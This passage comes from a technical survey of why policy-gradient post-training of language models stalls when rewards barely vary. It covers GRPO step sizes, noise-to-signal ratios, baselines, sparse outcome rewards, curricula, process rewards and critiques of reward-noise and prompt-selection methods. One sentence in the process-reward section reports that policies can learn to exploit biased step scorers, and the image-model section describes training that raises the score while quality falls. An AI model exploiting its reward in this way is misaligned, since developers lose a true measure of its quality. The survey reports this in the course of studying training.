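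A token-level version of the analysis replaces the limits on a whole response's score vector with limits for each token. For responses of typical length T, the safe step size then scales roughly as a · (1 − p)/T. The table compares this scaling with the steps that two algorithms take at a fixed learning rate. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by response length or standard deviation.

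| | Step size is proportional to | Ratio to the safe scaling |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | a · √(p(1 − p))/T | √(p/(1 − p)) |
| Dr. GRPO | a · p(1 − p) | p · T |

GRPO adapts correctly to response length, which may be why length normalisation makes training more stable. But the ratio of its scaling to the safe scaling rises from 1 at p = ½ to about 10 at p = 0.99. Suk and Duan suggest that the resulting overshooting could explain why training often stalls below a 100% success rate. Dr. GRPO does not overshoot in this way near p = 1, but it requires a lower learning rate for longer responses.

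The predicted dependence on length has stronger support than the predicted factor of 1 − p. A token-level collapse theorem shows that the dependence on length is unavoidable, up to constants. The factor 1 − p appears only in the condition that guarantees convergence, so violating that condition doesn't prove that training will stall.

Suk and Duan first tested the theory on a simulated problem with 100 possible actions, only one correct in each context, using exact gradients. The success rate followed the predicted S-curve as M increased, and some contexts converged while others never improved. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three mathematics datasets and found similar curves. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because M can never decrease and so rises alongside accuracy in any run where accuracy improves. The curves also do not test the step-size threshold or the collapse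 result.

A transformer satisfies the assumptions about score vectors as long as its parameters stay in a bounded region. But nobody knows G and S for a large model, so developers cannot calculate the threshold and must find a safe learning rate by trial and error. The theory extends to many prompts, with one success rate and one gradient gap for the whole set. GRPO fits this extension less well because it normalises each prompt separately, so its update may not point along the combined gradient gap.

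### Noise relative to signal

How misdirected a sampled update is depends on its *noise-to-signal ratio*, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the exact gradient. In the two-response example, it is possible to calculate this ratio exactly for a single sampled response:

| Success rate p | No baseline | Baseline p | Baseline 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 9,997 | 0 |
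| 0.01 | 99 | 97 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 97 | 0 |

The usual baseline is the expected reward, p. It barely reduces noise when success is rare, and near p = 1 it makes the gradient estimate far noisier than using no baseline. A baseline of 1 − p removes the noise entirely, because with only two responses, learning that one is wrong shows that the other is right. Training from p = 0.0001 still takes 5,009 units of time, because the baseline does not change the exact gradient, which is small there.

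*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) studies how the noise-to-signal ratio varies with the policy's parameters in control problems where the policy draws continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution. Let σ be the spread of the policy's actions and σ₀ the spread of the starting states. For a single-step linear system, the ratio grows as σ₀²/σ² when σ is much smaller than σ₀. The best policy in these problems is deterministic, so the ratio grows without limit as training approaches it.

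In one experiment on controlling an object's position and velocity, exact gradient ascent converged smoothly, while stochastic gradient descent and Adam oscillated near the optimum. In another experiment, a single inaccurate step near the optimum made the policy almost deterministic, and its performance collapsed. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, but it never happened with exact gradients, so sampling error was the cause. An entropy bonus can keep the target spread above zero, although noisy updates may still push the policy's spread far below that target.

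This blow-up does not carry over directly to language models. A Gaussian policy's score vectors grow without bound as σ shrinks, whereas a softmax limits their length for a given network. The ratio for a softmax policy can still be very large because the signal vanishes. Whether it rises near the optimum depends on the baseline, as the last row of the table shows.

### Better baselines and adaptive learning rates

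*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) derives the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate. This baseline is an average of the rewards, with each response weighted by the squared length of its score vector. With a KL penalty, the penalised reward replaces the reward. In the two-response example without a penalty, the baseline is 1 − p.

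In practice, the baseline for each response is computed from the other responses in its group. If every response in the group is wrong, the baseline is zero and the group still gives no signal.

When training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, they measured a noise-to-signal ratio of about 13,400 with their baseline, compared with 14,300 for GRPO, 16,700 for RLOO and 17,400 for PPO. The ratio is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples, so RLOO would need about 25% more samples to match their baseline, but GRPO would need only about 7% more.

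They also derive a learning rate from the ratio. Let R be the ratio for one sample, B the number of prompts in a batch and κ an upper limit on the objective's curvature. The rate that maximises the guaranteed improvement per step is

(1/κ) · 1/(1 + R/B).

With R = 13,400 and 100 prompts, this is 0.7% of the best rate for exact gradients. An estimate with that much noise is typically about 85 degrees from the exact gradient, almost as far as the updates in the collapse construction.

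This rule takes smaller steps when the signal is weak, so it slows training on a plateau. Mei and colleagues' normalised gradient takes longer steps there, but it relies on exact gradients and a tabular policy. Huang and colleagues allow for noise but use a single bound on curvature for the whole landscape.

The convergence theorem guarantees only that the average squared length of the gradient over t steps falls at least as fast as 1/√t. In the two-response example, the squared length is already 2 × 10⁻⁸ at p = 0.0001.

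The experiments were more encouraging. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.6% with GRPO, 85.9% with the new baseline and 87.2% with both the baseline and the adaptive rate. On the harder OlympiadBench, GRPO reached 23.1% and the new baseline 25.7%, but adding the adaptive rate to the baseline lowered accuracy to 24.6%. The adaptive rate also improved GRPO, although the theory doesn't cover GRPO or PPO because it requires a response's baseline to be independent of that response. The theory also assumes a limit on curvature, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice.

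### Reusing earlier gradient estimates

*Variance-reduced* policy gradient methods also reduce noise, by correcting the previous gradient estimate instead of starting afresh. They use the same samples to estimate the gradient at both the old and the new parameters. Much of the noise is common to both estimates and cancels in their difference. Adding this difference to the previous estimate gives an up-to-date estimate with relatively few new samples.

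*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) analyses a version of the variance-reduced method that draws each sample from the old or the new policy with equal probability. Each sample is weighted to correct for the policy it came from, and the equal mixture ensures that no weight exceeds 2. To get within ε of the best expected reward, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² sampled trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε³ in the known guarantee for the plain method. At ε = 0.01, that is ten thousand trajectories instead of a million, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on 1/ε² in the worst case.

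The constants matter a great deal on a flat objective. The theorem assumes bounded score vectors, as a softmax over fixed features has, and also a form of Łojasiewicz inequality,

V\* − V ≤ χ · ‖∇V‖ + ψ,

with the same χ and ψ for every permitted policy. The number of trajectories in the guarantee grows as χ³. If the permitted policies in the two-response example include p = 0.0001 and ψ is zero, χ must be at least 7,000, so χ³ exceeds 300 billion. Without a lower limit on p, no finite χ is large enough.

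Language models pose a further difficulty because shared parameters can create local maxima. The inequality can hold only if ψ is at least the reward lost at the worst of these maxima, and the theorem guarantees a result only to within ψ + ε of the best. Cesani and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a jointed body swim. On both tasks, one version reached high rewards with fewer trajectories than the plain method. For a language model, the method would also have to keep the previous parameters in memory and use the old policy to generate about half of the responses for each correction.

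## Long responses and rewards given only at the end

A policy may rarely succeed at a task that needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has L steps, each with d options of which only one is right, and the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. A policy that guesses uniformly succeeds with probability d^(−L).

The table is for d = 10 and a policy with a separate set of ten logits for each step. The last column gives the time exact policy gradient takes to raise the success rate to one half.

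| Steps | Success rate | Reward variance | Responses for a 95% chance of one success | Time to a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 29 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 299 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 2,995 | 430 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 1.1 billion |

When success is rare, the reward variance p(1 − p) is almost equal to the success rate p, so it also shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

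The policy's uncertainty about each token matters more than the number of tokens. A policy that gets each of 1,000 tokens right with probability 99.9% succeeds 37% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds about once in 23,000 responses.

### Flatness without a softmax

This flatness comes mainly from multiplying probabilities across steps, not from the softmax. When a whole response is one action and the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to a good response's probability is large even if that response is rare. But when each step has its own probabilities, the derivative with respect to one step's probability is the product of the others, which is 10⁻⁹ for ten steps with ten equally likely options each.

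*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a more general result about an agent on a chain of H + 2 states, with four actions in each state and a reward only at the far end. If the action that leads forward has probability below ¼ in every state, the gradient's norm is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for long enough chains. The same bound holds for higher derivatives up to an order that grows with H. For H = 1,000, the first and second derivatives both have norms below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy's value is at least 125 below the best possible value. Methods that use curvature to escape flat regions therefore don't help either.

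This limit applies to methods that search for a point where the gradient is small. Exploration algorithms that keep track of visited states do better, solving the chain with a number of samples polynomial in its length. They are harder to apply to text, where almost every partial response is a new state.

### A transformer that has to find the next operation

A check of the final answer also rewards responses that reach it by luck. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task where this happens. The prompt gives a starting state and L operations. The policy must apply the operations in order, writing down the state after each one, and earns a reward of 1 if the last state is right. There are d possible states and d possible operations, which form a group in which order matters.

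The policy is a one-layer transformer. Training changes only the attention layer, which has to find the next operation in the prompt. Another part, which stays fixed, already applies any single operation almost perfectly. Attention is uniform at the start of training, so the fixed part receives an equal blend of all L operations.

If an operation receives a share a of the attention, the state it leads to gets a weight of about d^(Ca) in the softmax, while unrelated states get about 1 each. The constant C describes how strongly the fixed part responds to its input. Under uniform attention, the weight is d^(C/L). This exceeds the combined weight of all the unrelated states only if L is below C, so C acts as a *critical horizon*.

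When C = 4 and d = 1,000, a policy with three operations has a 32% chance of choosing the right next state at each step, so it gets all three steps right about 3% of the time. With ten operations, the chance at each step falls to 1.4%, and the chance of getting all ten steps right is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Huang and colleagues prove that policy gradient solves problems of up to C operations in polynomially many steps. For problems of more than 2C operations, training starts in a region where the objective is exponentially flat. As long as no attention score exceeds 0.01, the expected reward is about 1/d and every entry of the gradient is at most of order d^(−cL), for some positive constant c. The scores start at zero, so training needs exponentially many steps to leave this region, even with exact gradients.

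Measuring reward variance would not reveal this problem, because the variance does not depend on the number of operations. A random final state is correct with probability 1/d, so the variance is about 0.001 for d = 1,000. Nearly all correct responses are lucky guesses whose intermediate steps are no better than those of incorrect responses, so the gradient gap between the two groups is tiny and the gradient vanishes.

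Supervised finetuning on the intermediate states escapes the flat region in polynomial time, for lengths up to a power of log d. It provides an error signal at every step, and each step starts from the correct previous state.

### How shorter problems make longer ones learnable

Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated one. Once attention has begun to favour the right operation sufficiently, the gradient for problems of length L is proportional to

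Δ^L · (1 − Δ).

| Δ | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

Short problems have a usable gradient before long ones do. Training on the short problems sharpens the attention that long problems also require, which raises Δ for the long problems until their gradient is usable too. Huang and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum* because the problems become learnable in order of difficulty without anyone scheduling them.

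The gaps between lengths determine how smoothly this works. In the theory, training draws lengths uniformly from a list that starts at C and grows by a ratio R each time. The plateau between mastering one length (a success rate of 99%) and visible progress on the next (1%) lasts, up to logarithmic factors and a factor common to both cases,

- on the order of d^(C−1) steps if R is very large;
- at most on the order of d^(CR/(C+R) − 1) steps if R is a constant of at least 2.

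For C = 4, R = 2 and d = 1,000, the first expression is a billion and the second is 10. When the gap is large, the longer problems provide no useful gradient until the policy has almost perfectly solved the shorter ones. By then, the factor 1 − Δ has made the gradient from the shorter problems tiny as well. Even this slow case takes only polynomial time in d, whereas training only on long problems takes exponential time.

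In a synthetic test with 96 states, a policy trained only on problems of length 5 reached nearly the maximum reward, while policies trained only on length 15 or 45 stayed on a plateau. Training on a mix of lengths 5, 15 and 45 led to fairly steady progress from one length to the next. With a mix of lengths 5 and 35, the success rate on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout training. The operations in this test formed a cyclic group, in which order doesn't matter, so the test doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

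Huang and colleagues also used GRPO to train two language models to multiply N-digit numbers, with a reward only for an exact answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three or four digits alone, but its accuracy stayed at zero for 1,000 steps when it was trained on five. Qwen3-4B-Base learned four, five and six digits when trained on each separately. When the training problems covered every length from three to nine digits, the smaller model learned the lengths one after another. When they covered only three, six and nine digits, it made no progress on nine.

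These runs are consistent with the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. With only eight responses per prompt, the stalled runs may have sampled too few correct answers. In the theory, problems differ in difficulty only by their number of steps, whereas in practice hard problems may require skills that easy ones don't.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for another task. The prompt lists the links of two chains and a starting point, and the policy must name the end of the chain containing that point. With enough examples that start near the end, a one-layer linear transformer learns in polynomial time to follow the chain link by link, and this method also works over longer distances. Without such examples, its responses hardly change even after exponentially long training. There are only two possible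 final answers, so a policy that wandered at random from a distant starting point would be right about half the time. The reward variance would then be close to its maximum of 0.25 while the gradient was almost zero.

An explicit curriculum can have the same benefit. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a tree with on the order of d branches at each step. A base model that chooses branches uniformly completes a correct path of depth ℓ with probability of order d^(−(ℓ+1)), but adding one step to a path it has already learned reduces the probability of success by a factor of only about d. If five stages each need 100 samples, the whole curriculum needs 500, while direct training on the final task needs 100⁵, or ten billion.

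The stages can lengthen the problems or gradually remove hints, where a hint is the first part of a correct solution. Outcome rewards alone do not supply what either option needs, so someone must provide easier problems that lead up to the hard one or partial solutions to it.

### Rewards for individual steps

A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps, while an *outcome reward* scores only the complete response. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) compares the two for autoregressive policies whose logits are linear in fixed features. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, with k options for each token. The process reward checks without error whether the response so far is correct.

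With outcome rewards, training may have to try on the order of k^N complete responses. With process rewards, it can try options for each token in turn until one passes, which takes on the order of N · k checks. For k = 32 and N = 128, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹² responses compared with 4,096 checks. The full bounds also depend on the desired error and on how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones.

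In an experiment of this size, supervised training left 4 of 32 groups of prompts with a success probability below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 steps of policy gradient with outcome rewards, their success probability was still about zero, whereas it rose with process rewards.

Other work finds less need for process rewards. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows how to convert a dataset of responses labelled only with total rewards into one with rewards for each step. If the dataset covers the relevant actions well, learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from process rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This is consistent with the exponential bound, which concerns the difficulty of finding good responses.

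Working out which step deserves credit can also be hard when the policy must collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a two-step task where the number of samples needed to learn from outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of reward features. Giving a reward for each step avoids this exponential growth.

Perfect checks of partial responses are rarely available, so developers usually train a model to score the steps. These models can be biased or poorly calibrated, and policies can learn to exploit them, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that, even with an approximate scorer of partial responses, sampling good responses can still take exponential computation unless the scorer has a small *Bellman error*. A small Bellman error means that the score for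 a partial response is close to the value implied by the scores one token later.

Group normalisation subtracts the average score for all steps. If early steps tend to score below that average, training suppresses them even in good responses. *PRPO* (2026) argues that this can cause a policy to collapse even when the process rewards are accurate, and combines those rewards with outcome rewards to prevent it.

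### Lower bounds that depend on the base model

A better algorithm cannot always avoid the exponential number of reward queries that outcome rewards can require. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of queries inversely proportional to the base model's success probability on the hard prompts it must learn. They also show that supervised training cannot generally guarantee a better starting point for these prompts unless it has enough examples to nearly solve the task by itself.

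As an illustration, Qwen3-8B and its base model each generated 64 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems. Each model gave no correct response to some problems. This is weak evidence of a true barrier, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 53% chance of producing no correct response in 64 attempts.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the samples drawn from the model separately from the rewards requested. They study softmax linear policies with a KL penalty. Their lower bound depends on coverage, which they measure by the largest factor K by which the penalised optimum raises any response's probability above the reference policy's. For rewards that differ by at most 1 and a policy with enough features, any algorithm that requests far fewer rewards than there are responses needs, in the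 worst case, at least on the order of

min{ K, e^(1/(2λ)) }

samples. At λ = 0.05, the second term is about 22,000. K itself cannot exceed e^(1/λ), or 485 million, however long the responses are, because the penalty limits how far the optimum can move.

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that can use far fewer rewards than samples, because it draws many responses but requests rewards only for those it selects as informative. The number of rewards is polynomial in the number of features and doesn't depend on K. They also prove, under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, that no efficient algorithm can achieve this if it explores only by sampling from softmax linear policies. Exploration therefore has to include a further selection step, and changing the training loss alone is not enough.

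Another of their algorithms avoids the exponential dependence on length while still using rewards only for complete responses. It replaces K with the largest factor by which any single token's probability has to rise. If the optimum doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens, the whole response becomes about a million times more likely, but the token-level factor is only 2. The guarantee assumes that the penalised optimum is an autoregressive policy with linear logits, which may not hold even when the reward is linear in the features.

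### Graded scores for whole responses

In RLHF proper, the reward model also scores only the finished response, but it can give partial credit. If the reward in the example with ten steps and ten options each is the share of correct steps, the initial reward variance is 0.009 instead of 10⁻¹⁰. Policy gradient then takes about 290 units of time to make half of all responses entirely correct, compared with 1.1 billion under the all-or-nothing reward. A single score at the end is enough for fast learning here because each correct step raises the score whether or not the others are right.

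Many ordinary requests are probably like this. A summary can be clearer or more accurate without being perfect, and a finetuned model already writes summaries of varying quality. The learned reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiments produced far higher reward variance than long chains of guesses do.

Graded scores don't rule out hard cases, however. The lower bound from Foster and colleagues holds for rewards linear in the features, and their framework allows the rewards to come from human labellers. If a user asks for a long proof and every attempt fails early, a reward model may give them all nearly the same low score. The objective is then about as flat as it would be if only the final result were checked.

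## Methods meant to speed up training on flat objectives

When all the likely responses earn about the same score, developers can try to speed up training by changing the algorithm's settings, the starting policy, the reward or the choice of prompts. Some of these changes shorten training considerably, but several papers justify the gain with arguments that don't support it.

### Learning rate, temperature and entropy

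In 2023, Razin and colleagues tried several common remedies on NarrativeQA, the question-answering dataset on which PPO had failed to raise the reward. The table shows average rewards over three runs.

| Change to the default PPO run | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Learning rate × 10 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Learning rate × 100 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate × 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
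| Temperature 1.5 | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.060 | 0.104 |
| Temperature 2.5 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| Entropy bonus 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Entropy bonus 1 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Supervised finetuning first | 0.537 | 0.544 |

No tested learning rate, temperature or entropy bonus gave a higher training reward than the default settings, whose reward was slightly below the pretrained model's 0.110. None of them reduced the number of prompts with low reward variance either.

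With exact gradients and a single prompt, a learning rate ten times higher would cut training time to a tenth. In a batch, though, it multiplies every prompt's contribution by the same factor, so flat prompts still contribute almost nothing to the update compared with the others. The higher rate also amplifies sampling noise, which may be why the reward collapsed.

Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax flattens the distribution. In the two-response example, a temperature of 2 would raise the good response's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.01. But a language model has many more possible bad responses, so flattening can make a good response less likely. Suppose a good response has probability 0.0001, a hundred common bad responses share 99%, and a billion very rare bad ones share the remaining 1%. Applied to whole responses, a temperature of 2 takes the square root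 of each probability and rescales the results. The billion rare responses then get more than 99% of the total, and the good response's probability falls to about 0.000003.

An entropy bonus has the same weakness. Razin and colleagues expected both methods to produce nonzero gradients that mostly pointed in useless directions.

### A short phase of supervised finetuning

Supervised finetuning before PPO raised the training reward to 0.537. Most of that gain came from the finetuning, which had reached 0.493 alone in the earlier comparison. But PPO did increase the reward after finetuning, which it had not done when it started from the pretrained model.

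The supervised phase could also be short. When it used 40% of the usual steps and example responses for only 1% of the inputs, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase. The shorter phase also considerably reduced the number of flat prompts.

The two-response example shows why a little supervision can be enough. From a success probability of 0.0001, exact policy gradient takes 5,009 units of time to reach one half. Supervised training by maximum likelihood raises the probability to 0.01 in only 2.3 units, and policy gradient can then reach one half in another 54. If the supervised phase continues to 0.1, it takes 3.6 units and policy gradient takes 6.6. The supervised phase only has to make good responses common enough for the reward to distinguish them from bad ones.

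The NarrativeQA result may overstate how much 1% of the labels would help a current model. T5-base often continued the text instead of answering, and a few examples can correct that on every prompt. But examples for some hard mathematics problems may not make the solutions to others more likely.

*MMR1* is a more recent but less conclusive example. Supervised finetuning on long worked solutions left a three-billion-parameter vision-language model's average over five benchmarks at 48.7 and lowered its MathVista score from 63.5 to 58.0. GRPO then raised the average to 51.8. The comparison doesn't include a run that skipped the supervised phase, so it can't show whether that phase helped GRPO.

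### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying every reward by a constant above 1 raises the reward variance, but without a KL penalty it only acts like a higher learning rate. The noise in the gradient estimate grows by the same factor as the gradient, so the noise-to-signal ratio stays the same. GRPO's normalisation and Adam largely cancel the change.

With a KL penalty of weight λ, multiplying the reward by ten is equivalent to dividing λ by ten and raising the learning rate tenfold. The policy can then move further from the reference policy, but the objective is no less flat at the start of training. Replacing the reference policy with the current policy partway through training also loosens the penalty, but it leaves the gradient of the expected reward unchanged.

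Rescaling rewards separately for each prompt gives flat prompts more weight relative to others, but small score differences may be mostly error. Suppose differences in quality give the scores on one prompt a standard deviation of 0.001, while the reward model's independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. About 99% of the reward variance is then error, and dividing by the standard deviation gives this error the same influence as a real difference on another prompt.

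*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation. Two popular reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt. The paper argues that normalisation makes training optimise for these tiny differences, so the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

### Margins and ensembles

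Another way to separate responses is to train the reward model with a margin. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m), which penalises the model unless the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by well over m.

With unlimited comparisons of two responses, a margin of 1 would raise a fitted reward gap of 0.1 to 0.19, a gap of 1 to 1.65, and a gap of 3 to 3.96. Part of this change is ordinary rescaling, which normalisation removes. The rest modestly stretches small gaps relative to large ones. If people choose the two responses equally often, the fitted gap is zero whatever the margin, so a margin can't create a preference that isn't in the data.

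Ensembles usually lower reward variance rather than raise it. Suppose each reward model's score is the response's quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error each have a variance of 0.1 across responses. A single model then has a reward variance of 0.2. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.12 but improves the training signal, because quality now accounts for 83% of the variance instead of 50%.

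Disagreement between an ensemble's members about a single response is another kind of variance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses it to make PPO more cautious where the reward is uncertain. Such a method is designed for reliability and may deliberately slow training.

### Adding random noise

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to a discrete reward before GRPO normalises rewards within each group. It draws a new noise value for each sampled response, from either a uniform distribution between −0.05 and 0.05 or a Gaussian with the same variance.

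The reported gains are large for such a simple change. Test accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its vision-language counterpart was as follows:

| Dataset | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 89.07 | 90.76 |
| MATH | 39.00 | 48.01 | 52.55 |
| Geometry3K | 40.43 | 43.10 | 44.67 |

Training with noise for 1,000 steps gave better results than 9,000 steps of ordinary GRPO. Earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, so Wei and colleagues also tested Llama and Mistral models and found similar gains on GSM8K.

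Wei and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on a lower bound on training time that Razin and colleagues proved in 2025. The bound is proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the average initial reward variance. Noise with variance σ² changes this expression to (v + σ²)^(−1/3), which is smaller, so Wei and colleagues conclude that noise can speed up training.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Proving that a run must take at least five hours does not shorten a run that must take at least ten. The actual time may stay the same or increase.

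In this case, exact policy gradient takes the same time with or without the noise. The noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on the response, so every response keeps the same expected reward. Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only adds variance to the gradient estimate.

The speedup is also much larger than the change in the bound would explain. The noise has a variance of about 0.0008. Even if v were only 0.01, adding the noise would lower the bound by less than 3%, whereas the reported reduction in steps was ninefold.

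Wei and colleagues also cite an upper bound on training time, of order 1/π(y) for a good response y. Razin and colleagues proved that bound for an inaccurate reward model built to favour y over every other response. Adding noise to an accurate reward does not produce such a model.

### Useful variance and noise

When a reward is partly random, its total variance splits into two terms:

Var(r) = Var( E[r | y] ) + E[ Var(r | y) ].

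The variance in expected reward between responses is useful because it affects the exact gradient. The other term, the variance across repeated scores of the same response, adds only noise.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses automatic graders that make random mistakes. Let J be one minus the sum of the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. With GRPO's normalisation, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by J divided by the reward's standard deviation. A grader that flips a coin has J = 0, so its rewards provide no signal even though their variance is 0.25, the highest possible.

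The lower bound can fall even when training slows, as happens with a less extreme grader. Suppose a policy succeeds 1% of the time, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 20% of wrong ones. These errors raise the total reward variance from 0.0099 to 0.165, which lowers the bound by a factor of about 2.6. Yet the exact gradient shrinks by 20%, and the time to reach a 50% success rate in the two-response example increases from 54 to 68 units.

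Noise might still help through GRPO's normalisation. If all eight rewards in a group are equal, ordinary GRPO makes no update from that group. With noise added to the rewards, GRPO divides by the noise's standard deviation, so the advantages are typically about 1 in size, however small the noise. The group then pushes the policy in a random direction about as strongly as an informative group would. These pushes average to zero, but they could move the policy off a point where the exact gradient vanishes, or prevent it from settling too early.

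This explanation fits Wei and colleagues' finding that noise had no visible effect when the reward was a continuous score from a reward model, which rarely produces exact ties. It fits less well with their finding that noise a fifth as large helped less, because normalisation should remove most of the difference in noise size in tied groups. The experiments support adding a small amount of noise to discrete rewards in GRPO, but why it works is unclear.

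*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines a related way of creating variance, which is to append artificial samples with zero reward to a group whose responses are all correct. With eight correct responses, adding one such sample gives each correct response an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises this to 0.97. The larger advantages did not improve performance. All the real responses still have equal advantages, and when nearly everything the policy produces is correct, their gradients average to almost zero.

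### When more variance does mean more gain

There is a different question for which higher variance is a good sign, namely how far the optimum under a KL penalty lies above the reference policy. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy with respect to 1/λ shows that, for large λ,

gain in expected reward ≈ Var(x)/λ,

where the variance is that under the reference policy. For the earlier policy with poor, fair and excellent responses, the variance is 0.065. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives a gain of 0.131, close to the true 0.143. At λ = 0.05 it gives 1.31, more than any policy could gain.

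*Learning from Failures* (2026) reports a similar relationship for contrastive post-training, which learns from bad responses as well as good ones. In controlled experiments with λ between 8 and 64, the improvement over supervised finetuning tracked reward variance divided by λ. Like the formula, these results describe the size of the available reward gain and don't show how long training takes to achieve it.

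### Choosing prompts by reward variance

Instead of changing the reward, developers can train on prompts where it already varies. *MMR1* gives each prompt a score

α · P(1 − P) + β · D,

where P is the share of correct answers among sampled responses and D measures how much the responses differ in wording. Half of each batch comes from sampling in proportion to this score and half from uniform sampling. In the main runs, the algorithm recalculates the scores every 35 steps from 32 new responses per prompt. For the full set of about 15,000 prompts, that is 480,000 responses each time.

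The three-billion-parameter model averaged 52.9 with this sampling method, compared with 51.8 for GRPO. The advantage appears fragile. The paper also reports results for 15 combinations of settings, mostly with fewer samples per prompt, and only four beat 51.8. The variance term alone gave 51.2, and diversity alone gave 51.0.

The theoretical case for the method has two gaps. Its "Variance–Progress Theorem" guarantees an improvement proportional to reward variance, but assumes that

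‖∇V‖² ≥ c · Var(x)

for some positive constant c. This assumption already contains the claim that high variance produces a large gradient. The paper says that it follows, under mild conditions, from a positive definite Fisher information matrix.

The earlier one-parameter policy with four responses is a counterexample. At θ = 0, its gradient is zero even though its Fisher information is positive (0.5) and its reward variance is at the maximum.

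The inequality does hold for a softmax linear policy if the reward is linear in the same features, with c equal to the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. But c is tiny where faster training is most needed, as in the two-response example when success is rare.

The argument for the diversity term has a more basic error. It derives a lower bound on reward variance from the assumption that two lines of reasoning differ in their chance of success by at most a constant times their distance. That assumption can only give an upper bound. For example, a thousand differently worded answers are diverse, but if they all fail, their reward variance is zero.

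### Allocating samples in stages

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) avoids a separate scoring phase. Its method, VIGOR, first samples two responses to every prompt in a batch. It then selects the half of the prompts with the highest reward variance and samples four more responses to each. It halves the selected group twice more in the same way, adding eight responses per prompt the first time and 16 the second. Prompts end up with 2, 6, 14 or 30 responses, and the average is eight, the same as in the GRPO runs used for comparison.

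| Model and task | GRPO | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, average of six mathematics benchmarks | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, same | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Instruct, same | 42.9 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming problems fully solved | 44.0 | 45.7 |

VIGOR needed up to 2.3 times fewer responses to reach a target accuracy in mathematics, and 1.49 times fewer to match GRPO's final result in programming. In an ablation with the 3B model, selecting prompts by variance worked better than selecting them by difficulty or at random. This is stronger evidence for using variance than the overall savings, because it shows that the gain did not come just from giving some prompts more samples.

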